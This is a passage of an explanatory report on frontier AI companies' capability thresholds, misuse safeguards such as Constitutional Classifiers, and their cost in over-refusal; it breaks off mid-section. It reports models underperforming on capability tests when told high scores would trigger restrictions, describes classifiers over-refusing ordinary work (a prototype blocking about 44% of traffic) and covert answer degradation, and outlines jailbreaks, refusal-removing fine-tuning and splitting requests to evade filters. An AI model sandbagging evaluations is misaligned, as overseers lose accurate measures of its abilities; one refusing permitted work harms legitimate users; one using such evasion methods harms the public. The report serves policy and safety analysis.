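# Safeguards applied to frontier AI models near dangerous capability thresholds, and what they cost in helpfulness

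## Capability thresholds, safeguards and how their cost is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, chiefly large language models that answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks with software tools. Much of what they can do is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful applications. Advice that helps a virologist rescue a failed experiment may also help someone trying to grow a pathogen, and a model that finds a flaw in a program can help people fix it or exploit it.

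The companies that build frontier AI models have written safety frameworks based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a company says stronger protections are needed. These protections are called safeguards, and they include any measure that limits the misuse of a released model. Companies often apply a threshold's safeguards before they have concluded that the model crosses it, a practice called precautionary activation here. This protects against a danger that nobody has confirmed, but it also makes the model less helpful to harmless users.

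### What a threshold measures

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier AI developers, so its reports are a good guide to its members' practices but less neutral about how well those practices work. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm itself, which hardly anyone can estimate reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how far the model brings a specific scenario within reach, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. The fourth kind, capability thresholds, are a compromise between directness and measurability and have become the most common kind for cyber risk.

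Most thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with other available tools such as web search. The frameworks usually require the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that, with such wording, each developer has to judge how much is too much.

A company can release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk down far enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which mark abilities that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards, from a later decision on whether training or deployment is acceptable.

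### Dangerous, or merely not ruled out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a sequence of increasingly expensive tests. Developers first compare the new model with an older one on standard question sets, which takes days. If the new model is clearly stronger, they test for "bottlenecks", the particular skills that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon. The most realistic and costly step simulates a large part of an attack, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials.

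Uplift studies compare people who work with the model against a control group that has only web search, and the difference in their success is the uplift. Language models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. This result is evidence against inferring danger directly from benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence about later models, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a negative result may reflect a small sample or the design of the trial. Such trials can also overstate the danger, because they give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

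Testers need a version of the model that does not refuse, because otherwise a low score may mean only that the model declined to answer. An attacker who gets past the refusals will then find more ability than the test measured. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only version, trained to answer every request, for internal testing. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, call this the "pre-mitigation" model and the protected product the "post-mitigation" one. Outsiders rarely get access to the pre-mitigation model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that external evaluators often work with limited information and little time, which lowers confidence in their results.

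Even a well-run test tends to give stronger evidence in one direction than the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the invented example of a multiple-choice exam on laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with a science degree score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the exam is much easier than helping someone at a real bench. The exam can therefore "rule out" the capability, but it cannot "rule it in", because a score above 60% is only slight evidence that the skill is present.

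As models improve, they pass the easier capability tests, and a company loses the ability to rule out danger well before it can confirm it. In between, it may activate safeguards as a precaution. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer whose model clears every identifiable bottleneck may add precautionary safeguards or run further tests, and some developers release the model to a limited group while testing continues, with safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result. This period of uncertainty may also lengthen if models underperform on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions. Heavy safeguards are thus poor evidence that a model is dangerous, since they often show only that the company could no longer demonstrate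 that it was safe.

### Kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on conversations in which it declines harmful requests, then reinforce that behaviour with ratings from people or another AI system. Safe-completion training, a gentler variant, teaches the model to give the harmless part of an answer to a dual-use question. Neither method removes the model's ability to give harmful answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals, and so can a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round them. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most forbidden requests. Developers patch jailbreaks as they find them, and the patches push models towards over-refusal, in which the model or a classifier refuses a harmless request.

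A classifier is a separate system that reads requests, responses or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) and determines whether to block them. The simplest is an ordinary language model instructed to look for harmful content. A language model trained for the job usually runs faster and uses less compute. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads activations, uses even less, though developers must generally retrain it for each new model. Filters on requests and responses are vulnerable to attackers who split a harmful project into steps that look innocent or spread the steps over several accounts. Cybersecurity requests are especially hard to classify because a defender and an intruder may type the same text.

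A company can respond to a flagged request without blocking it. With fallback, it passes the request to a less capable model, so the user gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also lists an experimental response called tar pitting, in which the system slows down or degrades its answers without telling the user. An attacker learns less from this than from an open refusal, but so does a legitimate researcher, who may then rely on the degraded answer.

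Account enforcement is based on a user's conduct over time. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns and bans its owner, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after a human has reviewed them. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back. These measures can be worthwhile even if some attackers get around them. Clymer and colleagues propose to judge safeguards by how long hired attackers, known as a red team, must spend to get each harmful request answered, and then to estimate how many real attackers would give up if it took them that long.

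Trusted access programmes lift some safeguards for vetted users, such as security teams that defend hospitals or power grids. They are the most direct remedy for over-refusal of specialists' requests, but people forge credentials, and vetted users change jobs. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements.

The last kind of safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers or account checks and could train away its refusals. The higher tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore pair misuse safeguards with stronger security against theft, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records. This security costs the company money and makes its work less convenient, but it doesn't block anyone's requests, so it has little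 effect on measures of lost helpfulness.

### Why most flags can be false

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard flags. Even a very accurate classifier can produce far more false positives than true ones, because harmful requests are rare. Let *p* be the harmful share of traffic, *r* the detection rate (the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags) and *f* the false positive rate (the share of harmless exchanges that it flags). Then

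share of flags that are truly harmful = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Take an illustrative 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, with *r* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.0005. The classifier catches 9.5 of the harmful exchanges on average. It also flags 0.05% of the other 999,990, which comes to about 500. Of roughly 510 flags, 1.9% are harmful. The same classifier looks entirely different where harm is more common:

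| Harmful share of traffic | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 (the example above) | 1.9% |

Other fields have the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. *PhreshPhish* (2025) gives the same formula for detecting phishing websites, and *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter for harmful text, warns that precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see. In the example, detecting every harmful case would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have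 to fall about fifty-fold, to roughly one in 100,000.

The classifier is still useful, because it stops nearly all harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000, a result many companies would gladly accept. But most of the people it flags are innocent, which limits how severe the response to a single flag can be. Giving 500 innocent people a fallback answer would annoy them, whereas banning them all to catch nine or ten attackers would be hard to defend.

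### Five measures of cost

**Refusals of harmless prompts on a test set.** Researchers collect harmless prompts, often ones that sound dangerous, and count how many the model refuses. The test is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat it. But researchers choose difficult prompts, so the refusal rate does not show how often the model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use. The rate also depends on how the prompts are worded. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested about 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases and found models that accepted one phrasing of a request and refused a close equivalent. It identified refusals by phrases such as "can't" and "sorry", a method that counts a vague, watered-down answer as a success.

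A company can measure **extra refusals on live traffic** by comparing how often real users are refused with the safeguard on and off, or by running a classifier silently and counting what it would have blocked. The result describes actual use, but only the company has the logs. Some of the extra refusals will have been correct, and the average hides how unevenly the false positives are spread across users. If 1% of users work in biology and receive nearly all the false positives, an overall increase of 0.1 percentage points means that about one in ten of their requests is refused, assuming they send as many requests as other users.

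**Share of sessions interrupted.** A coding session can run to hundreds of exchanges, and a single flag may derail it. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, a session of 200 exchanges has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, if flags are independent. In practice, false flags cluster in sessions on sensitive subjects, so the chance is lower in other sessions. The share of sessions interrupted reflects a programmer's experience better than a rate per exchange, but it counts an interruption that requires only a retry the same as one that ruins an afternoon's work.

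**Added computation.** Each classifier uses processing power and may delay the answer. Companies can express the extra computation as a percentage of what the model itself uses. This figure is precise but does not measure the classifier's accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a smaller monitoring model saves money but may make more mistakes.

**Change in benchmark score.** The cleanest design is a same-weights comparison, a test of one underlying model with its safeguards on and off. It is rare because, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) complains, companies typically keep the unprotected versions private. A helpful-only model is an imperfect substitute for the "off" condition, since its different training may change its answers to harmless questions too. Where a true comparison exists, the result follows a simple identity:

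average benchmark loss = share of tasks interrupted × average loss on those tasks

Tasks that the safeguards don't interrupt run on the same weights with and without them, so they contribute nothing to the difference in score apart from random variation between runs. If classifiers interrupt 5% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, and the full model would have solved 80% of those, blocking them lowers the score by 0.05 × 80 = 4 points. Handing them to a weaker model that solves 50% of them lowers it by 0.05 × (80 − 50) = 1.5 points. An average loss of 1.5 points could also come from interrupting 30% of tasks and lowering the success rate on those by 5 points, which users would experience very differently. The average also depends on how many sensitive tasks the benchmark contains. A set of routine web-programming problems may show no loss from a filter that makes the model nearly useless for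 security work. This calculation applies only to safeguards that interrupt tasks, such as classifiers, because refusal training changes the weights and so could change every answer the model gives.

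## How company frameworks define risk tiers and tie protections to them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, each publish a framework that pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. Anthropic wrote the first such framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have one. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar dangers, but differ more in what each company promises to do if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready.

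Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026.

### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers "non-novel" weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can do the work of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic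 has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and the model would have to support the team from design to deployment.

OpenAI's tiers are High and Critical. In its summary, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. Anthropic's CB-2 has no equivalent of this last condition, so a model that could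 make a known pathogen unaided would be Critical at OpenAI but might only be CB-1 at Anthropic.

Both companies use a fixed baseline for some of these comparisons. OpenAI compares High biological capability with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares CB-2 with a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If they used today's tools instead, the threshold would rise as competitors released stronger models, because each new model would add little to what people could already get, even if all the models were dangerous. Anthropic gives no baseline for CB-1.

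Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigations. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reached the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because this definition requires an estimate of expected harm, it is closer to a risk threshold than the other companies' definitions and harder to test directly. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

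### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches the Critical tier if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. These tiers describe what the model can do itself, whereas OpenAI's biology tiers mostly describe what a person could do with the model's help. Testers can therefore measure much of a model's cyber capability directly on software, without a trial involving novices.

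Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold. The company keeps its two cyber tiers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and explains in the RSP that it uses such documents where laws define catastrophic risk more specifically. This limits what the RSP guarantees for programmers and security researchers, because it requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports on the threats it lists, but not on cyberattacks.

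Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework applied the same test to cyberattacks as to weapons. A model met the threshold if it provided enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

### What each tier triggers

| Tier | Protections |
|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | "ASL-3 protections": classifiers at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and security against theft of the weights |
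| Anthropic CB-2 | Protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early |
| OpenAI High, biology | Misuse safeguards before external release; security controls |
| OpenAI High, cyber | The same, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, biology or cyber | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

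The move from CB-1 to CB-2 commits Anthropic to apply its classifiers to more subjects, but not necessarily to make its protections stronger. The wider coverage is likely to affect more legitimate scientists. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a higher standard. It says developers at CB-2 should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and should probably have security around level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

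The Critical row in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains no safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, pointed this out soon after the framework was published.

Google DeepMind (2025) applies some mitigations during normal development, before a model reaches a critical level. It also runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds designed to be crossed before that level. Applying mitigations early makes it harder for the public to tell which safeguards a given threshold has triggered.

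### Who decides, and what happens if safeguards are not ready

Insiders make the decisions at all three companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and the deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models pose much of the danger anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section "thin".

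Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then wait until it matches their protections. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

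Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily. In November it voluntarily suspended the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This suggests that a company may pause even when no rule forces it to, though it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

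OpenAI's written rules are stricter. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The rule for Critical models was first tested in August 2026, with a model called Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, prompted by Astra and a separate security incident. The largest planned training run remained on hold, while some work on Astra continued under the new controls.

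OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, the company released the model broadly with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The rule coincided with a real and costly slowdown, which a policy kept only for show would not have produced. But the rule was also flexible, because OpenAI had left the Critical safeguards unspecified for sixteen months, and the length of any halt depended on how quickly the company could write a standard and judge that it had met it.

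Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed general release of a model at a critical level only after a company governance body approved a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From safety levels to Risk Reports

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made a stronger commitment than it does now. It pledged not to train or deploy any model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had confirmed that the model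 crossed the threshold. The later CB-1 threshold keeps most of the CBRN-3 wording but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

The company had already relaxed several details by then:

- In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from each threshold.
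- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one.
- In May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It argued, for example, that the CBRN-3 danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft. That argument is sensible about novices, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company was correcting the standard or fitting it to the security it already had.

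Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found lists of required controls for future safety levels too rigid, and now prefers a strong argument that the risk is low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the employee who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The post acknowledges that people had easily read the old policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

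In exchange, the company took on new disclosure duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. It must also publish safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though these "are not hard commitments". External review of a Risk Report is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment.

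In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI says that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it under pressure.

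OpenAI has dropped commitments too. In its 2025 revision, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, saying that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and is better handled by other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The earlier framework's Critical tier had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests, and he thought such an ability still called for a response from OpenAI.

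### Arguments for and against tiers

The main argument for tiers is that they let a company reserve the most disruptive protections for the models and subjects that need them. A single standard for every model would either burden users of models too weak to be dangerous with strict classifiers or leave the strongest models with too little protection.

Tiers also let a company make commitments before a finished product and its revenue are at stake. These commitments are useful to outsiders if they are specific enough to check. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The lapses were small, but the company could report the delay only because it had set a definite deadline. It responded partly by making the policy more flexible, but outsiders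 cannot check a standard such as "a strong argument" the way they can check a deadline.

Another argument for thresholds is that they give engineers a target and time to test safeguards before they are needed. Anthropic considers the pressure on its engineers to prepare safeguards a success of its earlier policies. OpenAI described its planned biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold. In the Astra episode, however, OpenAI had to strengthen its controls in a hurry despite having more than a year's notice of the Critical tier.

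Critics object that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of this objection because it is one of the few that include a number. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI has automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

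Even with a number in the threshold, it was unclear whether Anthropic had met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after this review, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But experts disagreed for months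 about a threshold with a number in it, and terms like "significantly help" or "meaningful assistance" leave even more room for disagreement.

Vague wording in a framework is a more serious problem when companies assess themselves, because the company that profits from a release also interprets the wording. Outside review, such as METR's, is a partial remedy. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and extensive non-public data, and METR published a conclusion that the company had not reached. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the redactions had affected its findings. The review concerned AI research, so it offers little reassurance about the company's judgements on biology or cyberattacks.

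Another objection concerns clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and say so publicly, and it must keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's promises to delay depend even more directly on its competitors. If every company may relax when another does, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule. The companies reply that a pause by the most careful developer would do little good if the others carried on. That is plausible in a close race, but it is a better argument for common rules than for letting each company decide when its competitors' actions justify relaxing its own.

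### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores ran from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

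| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic's narrow lead comes from governance, since it averages 29% across the other three areas and OpenAI averages 33%. Within governance, Anthropic also has the highest score in the industry for having a dedicated executive risk officer, at 75%, while the median company scores zero. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Without that definition, outsiders can't judge whether a threshold is in the right place or whether the safeguards attached to it are sufficient.

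The combined row is the most useful for policy because it shows that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The absolute scores deserve less weight. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. Their criteria come from an earlier paper whose lead author also co-wrote this one, and they call the benchmark aspirational. They scored written promises, so a company with good practices but a short document scores badly, while one that breaks detailed promises still scores well. A framework could also earn credit for thresholds set far too high. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, so its 34% score does not apply to the current policy. The current policy discloses more, which the criteria reward, but replaces firm commitments with conditional ones,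 which they penalise.

### What the law requires

These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and legislators have since built on them. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. GovAI notes that New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' frameworks.

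California's approach makes it harder for companies to ignore their published promises, but it may also discourage them from making precise ones. A company can be fined for missing a date if it promises evaluations every three months, but faces little risk if it promises them "as appropriate". Minimum standards for all companies would reduce this incentive to be vague, and would also weaken the argument that a careful company cannot risk acting alone. Anthropic's chief executive now asks for such standards in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

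## Constitutional Classifiers: filters tested in experiments and on live traffic

Constitutional Classifiers are classifiers trained from a written list of rules to block help with weapons, and they are the benchmark for Anthropic's CB-1 protections. The company first used them in a higher-tier release with Claude Opus 4 and later extended the approach to cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5. Two studies measured how well the classifiers resist attack, how often they cause refusals and how much computing they need. Anthropic's staff ran both studies on the company's own models and traffic.

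### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to nearly every question in a long process. Novices also usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to them. If this argument is right, a filter can miss some harmful answers and still remove most of the danger.

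The developers build the filter in five steps:

1. They write a "constitution", a list in plain language of forbidden and permitted subjects. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or producing the most dangerous chemicals, and permits explanations of medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry.
2. A helpful-only model writes requests on all these subjects and then answers them. Another language model removes any accidental refusals.
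3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the subject however someone words it.
4. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers from contractors.
5. They train two language models on the result, one to judge requests (the input classifier) and one to judge answers (the output classifier).

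The list of permitted subjects protects harmless users and also helps classifiers stop attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples generated from it improved robustness by over 40%. Developers set the threshold score at which a classifier blocks so that false positives stay low. If the classifier mistakes homework questions for weapons questions, they have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking homework, and more attacks then get through.

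The input classifier judges the whole request at once. The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, so after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold, and it can't take that decision back. The training reflects this. If *s*ₜ is the classifier's estimate at token *t*, training uses the blended score

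*p*ₜ = (1 − ω)*s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

where ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, every token teaches the classifier something, which keeps the training stable. Later only the highest estimate so far counts, as it does in use.

When a classifier cuts an answer off midway, the user has already seen the beginning. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 1.17% would have shown the user harmful information before the cut-off.

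### The prototype refused almost half of all traffic

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at "over 3,000" hours. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but it may be too high because they calibrated it on self-reported hours.

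None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the graders required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed because of a bug in the software around the classifiers, so the safeguard also depends on the system that acts on the classifiers' decisions.

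Sharma and colleagues estimated how much partial success would help an attacker by modelling a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed. They assumed that each step works 95% of the time with an unguarded model. With a guarded one, they assumed the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and half an answer, which works 50% of the time, in the other 40%. Each step then has a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 chance of success. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). This calculation makes the filter look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't notice a failure and try again. Still, small losses of reliability multiply over a long project, which is why developers care so much about universal jailbreaks.

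The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to sell. A filter that blocks that much traffic will stop many attacks, so the red teaming showed only that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of attacks.

### The improved version and its uneven costs

For the next version, the developers greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied data. They also built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and limited the subject to chemical weapons. They tested the system with automatically generated jailbreak attempts, including kinds they had kept out of the training data. The model refused over 95% of these with the classifiers and 14% without them. The test included only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so the 14% measures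 Claude's resistance to selected attacks, not to harmful requests in general.

The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports that this rise was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that the filter had no effect on users.

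The refusal rate was also low because the classifiers covered a narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much. The wider coverage required at CB-2 could also raise refusals.

Even within one subject, the cost varied widely:

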